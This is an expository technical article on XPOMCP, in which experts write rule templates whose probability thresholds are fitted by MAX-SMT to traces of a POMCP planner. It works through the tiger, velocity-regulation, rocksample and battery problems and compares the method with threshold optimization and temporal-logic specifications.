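# Expert-written rules for judging and blocking risky actions of planning agents

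## Planning with a hidden state, and four test problems

A planning agent is a program that chooses its actions by predicting where they would lead. Some planning agents compute a policy in advance, which is a mapping from situations to actions that an engineer can read before the agent runs. Others work out each action only when they need it, by simulating many possible futures from the current situation, so they leave no written policy to inspect. Someone who knows the task can still write rules for when an action is acceptable. These rules make it possible to find bad decisions in a record of past behaviour, or to block bad decisions while the agent runs.

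XPOMCP is the most developed method of this kind. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli introduced it at the University of Verona in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021), and the same team later added explicit limits on risk in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (2023). XPOMCP examines one planner, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), and its rules refer to quantities that this planner tracks.

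### Beliefs and the tiger problem

The standard model of sequential choice under a hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of possible world states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that describe how each action changes the state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent never sees the state, only observations that depend on it probabilistically and so carry partial information about it. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, and a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards. *Rule-Based Policy Interpretation and Shielding for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, 2022) uses a factor of 0.95 for its test problems, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its value.

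The tiger problem is the usual small example. An agent faces two closed doors, with a treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other. Opening the treasure's door earns +10 and opening the tiger's door earns −100. The agent can also listen, which earns −1. It then hears a roar from the left or the right, but 15% of the time the roar comes from the wrong side. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door. The problem has two states (tiger left, tiger right) and three actions (open left, open right, listen).

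Because the state is hidden, the agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that a correctly computed belief is enough to act on, because no further detail about past actions and observations would improve the agent's estimate of the present state. A policy for a POMDP therefore maps beliefs to actions.

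The belief changes by Bayes' rule. For each possible new state, the agent multiplies the probability of having arrived there by the probability of the latest observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the observation matters. Suppose the agent starts at 0.5 for each side and hears a roar on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

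(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85.

A second roar on the left gives

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

If the second roar had come from the right, the two would have cancelled and the belief would have gone back to 0.5.

A 0.85 probability that the treasure is behind the right-hand door is too low to justify opening it. If the treasure is behind a door with probability q, opening that door is worth 10q − 100(1 − q), or 110q − 100. This is −45 at 0.5 and still −6.5 at 0.85, because a 15% chance of losing 100 outweighs an 85% chance of gaining 10. At 0.97 it is about +6.7. The agent should therefore listen for a second roar. Listening at 0.85 and then opening only if the new roar agrees with the first is worth about +3.5 over two steps, including the discount and the penalty for listening again after a disagreement.

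Tiger is small enough to solve exactly, and Kaelbling and colleagues did so. With a single step left, the agent should open a door only when its confidence exceeds 0.90, the point at which 110q − 100 equals −1, the reward for listening. With no fixed number of steps, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has roared twice more on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where a lead of two roars corresponds to a belief of 0.97. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five.

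Anyone can check a policy like that because it covers only a handful of situations. A reader who thinks 0.97 is too lax for a tiger can point to the exact place where the policy goes wrong.

### How POMCP chooses one action

Finding an exact optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard (in practice, out of reach for all but small cases) when the number of steps is limited, and undecidable when it is unlimited. In 2010, Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* proposed planning only from the agent's current belief instead of computing a full policy. Their algorithm, POMCP, uses a black-box simulator in place of explicit model probabilities. The simulator takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

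POMCP represents the belief as a collection of particles. Each particle is one guess at the full state, and the share of particles in a given state is the estimate of that state's probability. In the tiger problem, after one roar on the left, roughly 850 of 1,000 particles would have the tiger on the left and 150 would have it on the right.

To choose an action, the planner runs simulations, each of which treats one randomly drawn particle as the true state. In each simulation, the planner picks a first action, feeds the state and action to the simulator, receives an imagined observation and reward, uses the observation to pick the next action, and so on. All the simulations share a tree whose branches are sequences of actions and observations. While a simulation follows existing branches, the planner uses the statistics stored there to choose actions. When the simulation leaves the tree,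 the planner adds one new node and finishes the run with a crude default, such as random actions, until discounting makes further rewards negligible. It then adds up the discounted rewards and averages the total into its estimate for every action taken along the branch. For example, a simulation that listens first and then opens the correct door collects −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5 from those two steps.

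The next simulation starts from a new particle. After thousands of simulations, the average return for each first action approximates its value under the current belief. The agent takes the action with the highest average.

After a real observation, the agent updates its belief by keeping the particles that agree with what happened. If it listens again and hears the tiger on the left, about 722 of the 850 tiger-left particles and about 22 of the 150 tiger-right particles would have produced that roar in simulation. Of the particles kept, 97% have the tiger on the left, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave. POMCP saves computation here because it stores the states that its simulations pass through, so the branch matching the real action and observation already holds the new particles. It discards the rest of the tree. If too few particles remain, it can make new ones by slightly altering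 those it has.

One step of this procedure needs care, namely how a simulation picks its actions inside the tree. Always taking the action with the best average so far would lock in early luck. Trying all actions equally often would waste most simulations on actions that are plainly poor. POMCP takes the action with the highest value of

V(a) + c · √(log N / N(a)),

where V(a) is the average return of action a so far, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the node, and N(a) is the number of those that took a. The second term is a bonus for neglected actions. It shrinks as an action accumulates trials. The exploration constant c sets its size, and c has to suit the scale of the rewards, because the bonus competes with differences between average returns. Silver and Veness set it to the highest return minus the lowest return seen in trial runs. For tiger the natural value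 is 110, the distance from −100 to +10.

### Occasional bad actions, and no policy to read

Silver and Veness proved that the estimates converge to the true optimal values if the belief is correct, c is suitable and the number of simulations grows without limit. In practice, an agent has a fixed simulation budget and a hand-picked c, so its estimates can still be wrong.

An invented example shows how much c can matter. Suppose 1,000 simulations have passed through a node and only ten of them tried a particular action, which by bad luck averages 50 points below the leading action. With c at 110, its bonus is about 91 points against 9 for the leader, so the planner tries it again and can correct the mistake. With c at 40, the bonus is only 33, and the planner stays with the leader. The logarithm grows so slowly that, if the averages stayed the same, the planner would not try the neglected action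 again until about six million simulations had passed through the node. Mazzi and colleagues give POMCP 32,768 particles per decision on tiger, and the number of simulations usually equals the number of particles.

Whether this happens depends on the random draws. An agent with a faulty setting will choose well at most steps and badly at a few, so the fault is hard to notice in testing.

Too few simulations cause a similar problem for a different reason. At a belief of 0.85, opening a door is worth −6.5 on average. But ten simulated openings have about a one in five chance of never meeting the tiger, which makes the door look like a safe +10. With a hundred openings, that chance falls below one in ten million. Using fewer particles also represents the belief more coarsely. Running fewer simulations is still tempting because it makes decisions faster. Both mistakes are realistic, and the XPOMCP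 experiments introduce them deliberately.

An engineer who suspects such a fault has no stored policy to inspect, because POMCP computes an action for a belief only when the agent reaches that belief. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so nobody can tabulate the planner's actions for all of them in advance. The search tree behind each decision exists briefly, but it consists of averages over thousands of random simulations and contains nothing resembling a reason such as "the path is probably clear".

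One can collect a trace, which is a record of runs. Each run is a sequence of steps, and each step pairs a belief with the action the planner chose. A step may also include other facts, such as the robot's position. Mazzi and colleagues record 100 runs per trace for their robot problem. A trace shows what the agent did only at the beliefs it happened to reach. If the planner has a fault, the trace will contain some of the resulting bad actions, with nothing to distinguish them from the good ones.

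### Velocity regulation

In the running example for XPOMCP, a mobile robot must travel a fixed path quickly without hitting anything. The path has eight segments, each divided into subsegments of various lengths. Each segment has one of three difficulties (clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed), which applies to all its subsegments. The robot cannot see these difficulties, which have 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations across the path. It does know which subsegment it is in and how much time has passed.

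In each subsegment the robot picks one of three speeds. Slow earns the length of the subsegment, medium earns twice the length and fast three times. A collision costs 100. After each move the robot receives a report of obstacles or no obstacles, and this report is noisy. Mazzi lists the probabilities:

| Difficulty of the segment | Report of obstacles | Collision at slow speed | Collision at medium speed | Collision at high speed |
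|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Lightly obstructed | 0.79 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| Heavily obstructed | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The reports are weak evidence. Even a clear segment produces a report of obstacles 44% of the time, and the two obstructed kinds are hard to tell apart. If a robot starts with equal belief in all three difficulties, one report of no obstacles should raise its belief in a clear segment from 0.33 to 0.62, a second to 0.83, and a third to 0.94. The robot will often reach the end of a segment still unsure how difficult it was.

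Only the slow speed is free of risk everywhere, but a robot that always uses it gives up most of the available reward. An expert would expect the robot to go fast only when it is confident that the segment is clear, though it is harder to say how confident it should be. Mazzi and colleagues take 1.4 metres as a long subsegment when they calculate the range of rewards (which gives a proper c of about 103). Over that length, high speed earns 4.2 and medium speed earns 2.8. Even in a segment known for certain to be clear, high speed carries an expected collision penalty of 0.028 × 100 = 2.8, which reduces its net reward to 1.4, while medium speed carries no penalty. Taken at face value, the published numbers therefore favour medium speed even there, so a planner that goes fast at high confidence does what an expert would expect but may not be optimal.

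### Rocksample and battery

In rocksample, a robot explores an 11 × 11 grid that contains 11 rocks. It knows where the rocks are but not which of them are valuable. Sampling a valuable rock earns 10 points, and sampling a worthless one loses 100 in the version that Mazzi and colleagues test. The robot can check any rock from a distance with a sensor, which is perfectly accurate at the rock itself but falls toward 50% accuracy for rocks far away. The robot therefore has to travel to get reliable readings, and each move loses 1 point. The run ends when the robot leaves the grid, which earns 10 points at the eastern edge and loses 100 at any other. The robot's position and the values of the rocks together give 247,808 possible states. Sampling is the dangerous action, and the relevant belief is the probability that the rock at the robot's position is valuable.

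In the battery problem, a robot must cross 35 segments on a battery of 10 units. Each segment uses up a unit with probability 0.8. The robot cannot see the true charge and can only check a gauge that reads too high 5% of the time and too low another 5%. Recharging stations lie three to six segments apart. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, -5 for each recharge, and -100 for running out of charge away from a station. Driving past a station does no immediate damage, but the battery may die several segments later, so whoever judges the decision has to compare the likely charge with the distance to the next station.

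Mazzi and colleagues could compute an exact optimal policy only for tiger. The other three problems are too large, so an action in them can't easily be judged by comparing it with the best one. But a person who knows the task can still understand any of the four problems. A warehouse engineer has no opinion about exploration constants or search trees, but knows that a robot should not race down an aisle that is probably cluttered. The question is what an expert who knows the task, but not the planner's inner workings, can say about which actions are acceptable.

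## What the expert writes

The expert writes a rule template, which uses a connective such as "only when" to link an action to a formula about probabilities in the belief. Some numbers in the formula, called thresholds, are left open. The expert may also attach hard requirements that the thresholds must meet whatever the trace shows. A solver later turns the template into a rule by choosing the thresholds that best match a trace.

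In Mazzi and colleagues' approach, an expert writes a template to ask a question about the planner. For example, an expert writes "move fast when the probability of a clear path is at least x" to ask what value of x the planner used in practice.

### From a sentence to a template

In their 2023 paper, Mazzi and colleagues provide a small formal language for expressing sentences such as "the robot should move fast only if it is confident that the path is clear". The language is based on SMT-LIB, a standard notation for logic problems that involve arithmetic. To translate the sentence, the expert must decide several things that the English leaves open.

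The expert first writes a header that lists what the trace contains. For velocity regulation, the header lists three actions (SpeedL, SpeedM and SpeedF, for slow, medium and fast) and gives the format of the belief. It also lists fixed facts about the map, such as the number of segments, and the robot's current segment and subsegment, which change from step to step.

Next, the expert has to express "the path is clear" as a number. The belief covers 6,561 combinations of difficulties, too many to write about one at a time, so the expert defines a function, diff(belief, s, d), that returns the probability that segment s has difficulty d, where 0 means clear, 1 lightly obstructed and 2 heavily obstructed. If the current segment is clear in 930 of 1,000 particles, diff(belief, seg, 0) is 0.93. This step also narrows "the path" to the segment the robot is in. Mazzi and colleagues accept that simplification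 to keep the rule short, although they expect the confidence the planner requires to vary with the segment's length and the time elapsed.

"Confident" becomes a threshold, x1, which the expert declares as a probability. An expert who is sure that any figure below 0.9 would be reckless can add that as a hard requirement in a "where" clause. With p0 for the probability that the current segment is clear and p2 for the probability that it is heavily obstructed, the template is:

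```
declare-var x1, x2 prob;        (two open thresholds between 0 and 1)
declare-rule                    (the template itself)
  action SpeedF ⇔ p0 ≥ x1 ∨ p2 ≤ x2
  where x1 ≥ 0.9                (the hard requirement)
```

The symbol ∨ ("or") adds a condition that the English sentence did not contain. The robot may also move fast when a heavily obstructed segment is sufficiently unlikely. If the robot were certain that the segment is lightly obstructed, p2 would be 0 and the condition would hold, even though moving fast in such a segment carries an 11% chance of collision. The robot's noisy reports will seldom produce this belief, but the template allows it, and an expert could easily miss this case when reading the formula.

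### Only when, whenever, exactly when

The language has three connectives. "Only when" (⇒) means the agent takes the action only if the formula holds. "Whenever" (⇐) means the agent must take the action if the formula holds. "Exactly when" (⇔) combines the two.

Suppose the formula is simply p0 ≥ 0.9 and the robot believes with probability 0.95 that its segment is clear, yet chooses medium speed. Under "only when" it has done nothing wrong, because that connective restricts only fast moves. Under "whenever" it has committed a violation, since it should have gone fast. "Exactly when" also yields a violation at this belief, and differs from "whenever" only at beliefs where the formula fails:

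| Belief that the segment is clear | Speed chosen | Only when | Whenever | Exactly when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Fast | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| 0.95 | Medium | Agrees | Violation | Violation |
| 0.70 | Fast | Violation | Agrees | Violation |
| 0.70 | Medium | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

The original sentence contained "only if", which corresponds to the first connective, but Mazzi and colleagues use "exactly when" for velocity regulation and the other three problems. There is a good reason to do so when the thresholds come from a trace, because it takes both "only when" and "whenever" to determine a threshold. Under "only when" alone, a very low threshold would agree with every fast move in the trace, so nothing would require a higher one. With "whenever" alone, a threshold of 1 would fit almost as well.

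The drawback is that timid decisions now count as violations, as well as reckless ones. A robot that slows down at 0.95 wastes time, while one that speeds up at 0.70 may hit something. An expert who cares only about safety has to separate the two kinds afterwards.

### Templates for tiger, rocksample and battery

The tiger template covers all three actions. The agent should listen exactly when p(right) ≤ x1 and p(left) ≤ x2, open the right door exactly when p(right) ≥ x3, and open the left door exactly when p(left) ≥ x4. The hard requirements are x1 = x2, x3 = x4 and x3 > 0.9. The two equalities are there because the agent has no reason to demand more confidence for one door than for the other. The limit of 0.9 reflects a judgement that no one should accept more than a 10% chance of meeting the tiger.

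The listening threshold and the opening threshold can be set independently. If x1 is below x3, no action satisfies the rule for beliefs between them.

The template makes sense only if p(right) is the probability that the treasure is behind the right-hand door. The 2023 paper instead defines the belief by the tiger's position, and explains the 0.9 limit as being 90% sure of finding the tiger behind the door. Taken literally, that would send the agent to the tiger. The experimental results fit only the treasure reading, so the mistake is probably only in the text, but it shows how easily a condition can be reversed even in a problem with two states.

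For rocksample, Mazzi and colleagues write a template only for sampling. The robot should sample exactly when it is at a rock's position, has not already sampled that rock, and believes with probability at least u that the rock is valuable, where u is at least 0.8. Most of these conditions involve no numbers. To express "not already sampled", the expert defines a function that searches the earlier steps of the same run for a sample action at the same place. The robot violates the template if it samples a rock whose probability of being valuable is below u, or checks a rock whose probability is already above u.

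The floor of 0.8 is surprisingly low. Sampling at 0.8 has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and the expected reward turns positive only above about 0.91. A robot at the rock could instead check it without error. The hard requirement therefore blocks the riskiest sampling but still allows some that loses reward on average.

In the battery problem, Mazzi and colleagues write the rule template for recharging, although moving is the more obvious candidate because it drains the battery. The robot should recharge exactly when it is at a station and its probability of reaching the next station is below u. They calculate that probability from the believed charge and the known distance, with one formula for each distance. All the formulas use the same u, so the accepted risk does not depend on how far away the next station is. The expert specifies that distance and charge matter together,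 but leaves u free and sets no minimum for it.

Which half of "exactly when" protects the robot also depends on the action. For fast driving and sampling, it is the "only when" half, which stops the robot from acting without enough confidence. For recharging, it is the "whenever" half, because the danger is failing to recharge. The "only when" half of the recharging rule just prevents unnecessary stops, which carry a 5-point penalty each.

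### Why not a penalty, or a temporal-logic formula?

The standard way to steer a POMDP agent away from a bad outcome is to attach a large penalty to it, which sets the confidence required to act only indirectly. In Tiger, with one step left and a penalty of C for meeting the tiger, opening a door at confidence q is worth 10q − C(1 − q), and listening is worth −1. Opening is better when q exceeds (C − 1)/(C + 10), which is 0.90 for the usual penalty of 100. An engineer who wants a threshold of 0.99 can write x3 ≥ 0.99 in a template, but would have to raise the penalty to 1,090 to get the same threshold through rewards. That penalty is right only for the last step and has to be recalculated whenever another reward changes. It also increases the range of rewards from 110 to 1,100, so the exploration constant c has to grow tenfold, which alters how the planner spends its simulations.

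Tiger is an easy case, but Mazzi and colleagues argue that in larger problems the relationship between reward and risk is often impossible to evaluate. Still, a penalty applies in every situation, including those the expert never thought of, and lets the planner weigh the danger against everything else, while a template covers only the actions and conditions that someone wrote down.

One might try to combine the two by rewarding the agent for acting when it holds suitable beliefs. Bramblett and Srivastava warn in *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs* that this can lead to wireheading, where an agent earns reward by manipulating the quantity that determines the reward instead of improving the world. For example, an agent rewarded for being confident has a reason to raise its confidence even when doing so doesn't help with its task.

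Temporal logic is the more established formal alternative. Its formulas describe sequences, with operators such as G (always), X (at the next step) and U (until). Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give the example of a robot that must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

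A run of pickup, pickup, deliver breaks this requirement, although each action could be reasonable on its own. *TIMID* (2026), a study of mistakes in videos of robots, puts such cases in a separate class of "procedural" mistakes, which include steps in the wrong order and skipped prerequisites. A rule template judges one step at a time, so it misses these mistakes unless the expert defines a function that checks earlier steps in the run, as the rocksample template does.

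An ordinary temporal-logic formula cannot express uncertainty. For example, "the robot never drives fast in an obstructed segment" describes the true state, which the robot does not know. A rule template instead sets the confidence required for each action. Both can be written as forms with gaps. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) uses a library of recurring patterns such as "visit", "avoid" and "patrol". The gaps in these patterns take places, objects or actions, whereas those in a rule template take numbers.

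### Optimizing the thresholds instead

Bramblett and Srivastava, who presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, start from almost the same kind of statement as Mazzi and colleagues and use it differently. In their running example, a robot has lost contact with its spaceship and does not know which of the two is broken. The user would rather risk an unnecessary repair of the robot than of the ship. The instruction is that if the robot is probably broken, it should repair itself; otherwise, if the ship is probably broken, it should repair the ship. Each "probably" becomes a belief-state query, which compares a probability in the belief with an open threshold:

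Pr[broken(robot)] > Θ1, and then Pr[broken(ship)] > Θ2.

A final "otherwise" covers all remaining beliefs. Once the thresholds have values, the list gives exactly one action for every belief, so it is a complete policy and needs no separate planner. A rule template can omit most actions because POMCP still makes the decisions.

The main difference is that XPOMCP chooses thresholds that match what a planner did, while Bramblett and Srivastava choose thresholds that minimize the expected cost. Their method needs no trace, and the cost in their setting is the number of steps to the goal.

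A threshold can take infinitely many values, but they prove that only finitely many cases matter when the number of steps is limited. In Tiger, for example, an agent that starts at a confidence of 0.5 and listens can reach 0.85 or 0.97 but nothing in between. A threshold of 0.86 for opening a door therefore produces the same behaviour as one of 0.96, and the expected cost changes only where a threshold crosses a confidence the agent can reach. Their algorithm divides the range of thresholds into regions that produce the same behaviour and concentrates its simulations on the promising ones.

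They tested it on four problems, including a car changing lanes and a version of rocksample in which sampling a bad rock destroys the robot. On three of them, policies with random thresholds had more than three times the expected cost of the same policies with optimized thresholds. So a user who gets the form of a policy right but guesses the thresholds can still end up with a poor policy.

DESPOT, a general POMDP planner that was not given the users' instructions, had a lower expected cost than the planner that followed them, by 20.0% on variants of the spaceship problem and 13.3% on variants of an errand problem in a city. But its behaviour was consistent with the instructions, for any choice of thresholds, in only 7.3% of spaceship runs and in none of the errand runs.

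Optimization can also set a threshold that no longer matches the expert's wording. With a limit of 12 steps, one of the two low-cost regions in the spaceship problem has Θ1 at 0.16 or less, so the robot would treat a 17% chance of being broken as a "high" likelihood. Bramblett and Srivastava explain that with so little time, the best strategy is to pick a repair station and go there regardless of the evidence. A hard requirement such as Θ1 ≥ 0.8 would exclude that region, but it would also rule out some low-cost policies.

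### Do experts know the form?

Rule templates assume that people know the form of a good rule better than its numbers. The numbers in the templates support the idea that people are less reliable about numbers. Mazzi and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.8 for fast driving in a 2020 workshop paper but at least 0.9 in the later papers, and their minimum for sampling rocks is below the break-even point.

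The first half is less secure. The workshop paper *Policy Interpretation for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, by Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, shows an expert working through three versions of the velocity template on a trace of 370 steps. The first version had the same form as the one above, and the fitted rule differed from the planner's choice on six steps. In three of them, the robot drove slowly although it was 88% to 96% confident that the segment was clear. All three occurred in the shortest subsegment of the map, where driving fast gains very little, and the template did not account for length. In the other three, the robot drove fast at confidences of 78.9%, 81.9% and 82.8%.

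The expert then excluded the short subsegment and added a condition that allowed fast driving at a somewhat lower p0 if most of the remaining probability was on "lightly obstructed". These changes reduced the disagreements to two. However, the requirement of at least 0.8 applied only to the original threshold, and the new threshold was fitted at 0.789, so the revision made the rule agree with the planner by allowing a confidence that the expert had earlier ruled out.

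A third version added a template for slow driving, and disagreements rose to 38. In 35 of them the robot chose medium speed where the rule called for slow, sometimes when its beliefs were almost uniform across the three difficulties. Here Mazzi and colleagues take the opposite approach and suggest that someone who finds this risk unacceptable should change the planner, for example by giving it more particles. When a template and a trace disagree, either can be wrong, and only the expert can decide which.

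It is also unclear when to stop revising. The 2021 paper kept the extra condition for fast driving and the 2023 paper dropped it, but both versions failed on 33 of the 3,500 decisions in the same trace.

Mazzi and colleagues call the reliance on templates a strength but also a limitation, because a suitable template may be complex or unknown even to experts, and because the approach is prone to bias. It cannot be used where nobody knows the structure of the problem in advance. They suggest inductive logic programming as a possible remedy. It learns whole rules from examples, but it needs far more data and is hard to combine with safety requirements. They wrote the templates for all four problems themselves, so their experiments don't show how well a warehouse engineer would write them.

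Studies of temporal logic give some idea, a discouraging one, of what to expect from other people. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that software applies a formula even if the user has misunderstood it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) asked 62 adults whether given formulas would always lead a robot to win a simple game of capture the flag. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, a variant that can include numerical thresholds, and participants were right 45% of the time on average. A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), measured an average of 65%. Having participants work actively with the formulas, with or without feedback, made no significant difference. These formulas describe whole sequences of behaviour and are harder to read than a template with two thresholds, so the error rates do not carry over directly, but the "or" in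 the velocity template and the reversed tiger are mistakes of the same kind.

Tools can help people compare a formula with what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents formulas for dangerous traffic situations, written with a program that displays example behaviours for each draft. The paper reports that the program was useful even for people trained in logic.

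More recent work tries to spare users from writing formulas. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes between explicit input, which includes plain English translated by a language model, and learning from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour. XPOMCP combines the two, since the expert writes the form of a rule by hand and the numbers in it come from examples. Because these examples aren't labelled as good or bad, the expert's form and hard requirements matter even more.

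Roy and Huang have the user label whole runs as acceptable or not and answer questions in ordinary language. Their program keeps every formula that fits the labels, then requests a label for a run on which two remaining formulas disagree. On 36 target formulas, it needed on average fewer than seven labels beyond the first ten, and correct hints cut the number of questions by up to 16%. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) applies a similar idea to software, and chooses between two readings of a programmer's sentence by presenting a concrete case where they differ.

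This kind of question would suit the velocity template well. An expert would probably say no if asked whether the robot may drive fast when it is certain that the segment is lightly obstructed, and the "or" would then have to be removed. But both 2026 experiments used simulated users that already had the correct formula and could answer every question from it.

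## How a rule's thresholds are fitted to recorded behaviour

A solver takes a rule template and a trace, and searches for thresholds that make the rule match as many recorded decisions as possible while meeting the expert's hard requirements. These thresholds describe the planner's past behaviour. Whether they are also a sensible standard for judging its actions depends on how many of the recorded decisions were bad and what the planner believed when it made them.

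### Hard and soft clauses

Satisfiability is the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. In the basic version, every variable is either true or false. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) also allows statements from a branch of mathematics such as arithmetic. For example, "x ≥ 0.9, and either x ≤ 0.93 or x ≤ 0.4" is an SMT formula, and x = 0.92 satisfies it. XPOMCP uses linear arithmetic on real numbers, so a template can add thresholds or multiply them by fixed numbers, but cannot multiply one threshold by another.

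An ordinary SMT solver would be of little use on a trace, because when recorded decisions conflict it only reports that the formula has no solution. For example, if a robot once drove fast at a confidence of 0.93 and once chose medium speed at 0.95, no single threshold fits both decisions. Mazzi and colleagues expect such conflicts in almost every real trace, so they use MAX-SMT, an optimizing form of SMT that separates hard clauses from soft ones. A solution must satisfy every hard clause and as many soft clauses as possible. The problem has no solution only if the hard clauses contradict one another.

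In XPOMCP, the hard clauses keep every threshold between 0 and 1 and enforce any conditions the expert wrote after "where". The soft clauses come from the recorded decisions.

### One clause per decision

The fitting procedure, which Mazzi and colleagues call rule synthesis, goes through the trace step by step. At each step, it puts the probabilities from the recorded belief into the template's formula, leaving only the thresholds unknown. The formula should be true exactly when the agent took the action that the template covers, so the procedure adds the formula as a clause if the agent took that action and adds its negation otherwise.

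The procedure makes a clause soft by joining it with an "or" to a new dummy variable. The solver can then satisfy the pair either by finding thresholds that make the clause true or by setting the dummy variable to true, which always works but adds 1 to a total penalty. The solver looks for the thresholds with the lowest total penalty. Each dummy variable that is still true at the end marks a decision that the rule fails to explain.

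A small invented trace shows how this works. The template is "move fast exactly when p0 ≥ x", where p0 is the probability that the current segment is clear, and the expert requires x to be at least 0.9. The trace has six steps:

| p0 | Speed chosen | Clause | Result with x = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Fast | x ≤ 0.97 | True |
| 0.93 | Fast | x ≤ 0.93 | True |
| 0.91 | Fast | x ≤ 0.91 | True |
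| 0.40 | Fast | x ≤ 0.40 | False, so the dummy variable absorbs it |
| 0.88 | Not fast | x > 0.88 | True |
| 0.60 | Not fast | x > 0.60 | True |

The step at 0.40 contradicts the hard requirement, so at least one clause must go unsatisfied. Any x from 0.90 to 0.91 satisfies the other five. With a higher x, the clause for the fast move at 0.91 would also go unsatisfied, making two in total.

The threshold x can still take any value between 0.90 and 0.91. XPOMCP chooses the value with a second optimization, which keeps the set of steps the rule explains unchanged. It moves the thresholds as close as possible to the beliefs at which the agent took the action, so here x becomes 0.91.

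This convention is cautious for fast driving, because the rule then permits high speed only at levels of confidence where the planner has used it. It has the opposite effect for recharging. The battery rule requires the robot to recharge when its chance of reaching the next station is below u. Setting u just above the highest chance at which the robot did recharge gives the lowest u that fits, so the rule requires the fewest recharges.

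Each violation adds 1 to the cost, whatever its size, so driving fast at 0.40 adds as much as driving fast at 0.899 would. A single extreme decision therefore cannot shift the threshold the way it would shift an average.

A group of wild decisions can shift the threshold, however. Suppose the robot had also driven fast at 0.45 and 0.50. Without the hard requirement, x = 0.91 would now fail to explain three steps. x = 0.40 would explain all six fast moves and fail on only two steps, the slower moves at 0.88 and 0.60, so the solver would choose it. The fitted rule would then allow the robot to drive fast with a 40% chance of a clear segment. With the hard requirement, the threshold stays at 0.91 and the solver leaves three steps unexplained instead of one.

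MAX-SMT is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The cases here are manageable because a template has only a few thresholds and the number of dummy variables grows in proportion to the trace's length. The solver, Z3, can also discard many steps whose beliefs are too similar to add anything. POMCP takes an average of 158 seconds to produce a tiger trace of 1,000 runs, and XPOMCP analyses it in less than 15 seconds. A velocity regulation trace with 3,500 decisions takes about 70 seconds to analyse.

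### The gap in the tiger rule

Mazzi and colleagues produced one trace of the tiger problem with c set to 40 instead of the correct 110, and XPOMCP fitted a rule to it. Under this rule, the agent should listen exactly when neither door has a probability above 0.847 of hiding the treasure, and open a door exactly when that door's probability is at least 0.966.

The rule allows no action when the agent's confidence is between 0.847 and 0.966. Mazzi and colleagues explain that the trace contains no beliefs in this gap, so XPOMCP has nothing to fit there. Listening raises the agent's confidence from 0.5 to 0.85 and then to 0.97. POMCP's estimates scatter slightly around these values because it uses a finite number of particles, but they do not come close to 0.90.

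This explains most of the gap, but the lower number, 0.847, is odd. The exact belief after one roar is 0.85, which is just above it, so the rule would forbid listening at a belief where the best policy is to listen. The 2021 paper by Mazzi and colleagues displays the same rule, but the text below it gives the two thresholds as 0.8638 and 0.9644. A threshold of 0.8638 would allow listening at 0.85.

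The published counts suggest that 0.847 is right and that it reflects the planner's fault. The rule disagrees with 1,058 of the 2,659 steps, but only 637 of those are real errors. The other 421 are correct decisions, which makes sense if the faulty planner, after hearing one roar, opened a door more often than it listened again. A listening threshold just below 0.85 would then minimise the fitting penalty, because disagreeing with the correct decisions to listen adds less to the penalty than disagreeing with the premature openings.

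By the same reasoning, the threshold for opening a door would have fallen to about 0.85 if the expert had not required it to be above 0.9. The trace contains no beliefs between 0.9 and 0.966, so the solver raised the threshold to 0.966, the nearest observed belief. This value therefore depends more on the hard requirement and the accuracy of the agent's hearing than on the planner's usual behaviour.

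### When the fitted numbers follow the planner's mistakes

Beliefs in velocity regulation are spread over a much wider range, so the fitted thresholds can move more freely. Mazzi and colleagues fitted the same template to traces from planners with four values of c, of which 103 is the proper one. The robot may drive fast if either condition holds:

| Exploration constant c | Segment is clear with probability at least | Segment is heavily obstructed with probability at most |
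|---|---|---|
| 103 | 0.911 | 0.007 |
| 90 | 0.910 | 0.011 |
| 70 | 0.898 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.828 | 0.070 |

In this experiment, a hard limit of 5% on collision risk replaced the earlier floor of 0.9, so the first threshold could fall below 0.9.

A lower c made the planner more reckless, and the rule fitted to its behaviour became looser. The change in the second threshold matters because, at c = 50, the rule allows a robot to drive fast when it gives its segment a 30% chance of being clear, a 63% chance of being lightly obstructed and a 7% chance of being heavily obstructed. Using this rule to judge the c = 50 planner would mean comparing the planner with its own reckless behaviour.

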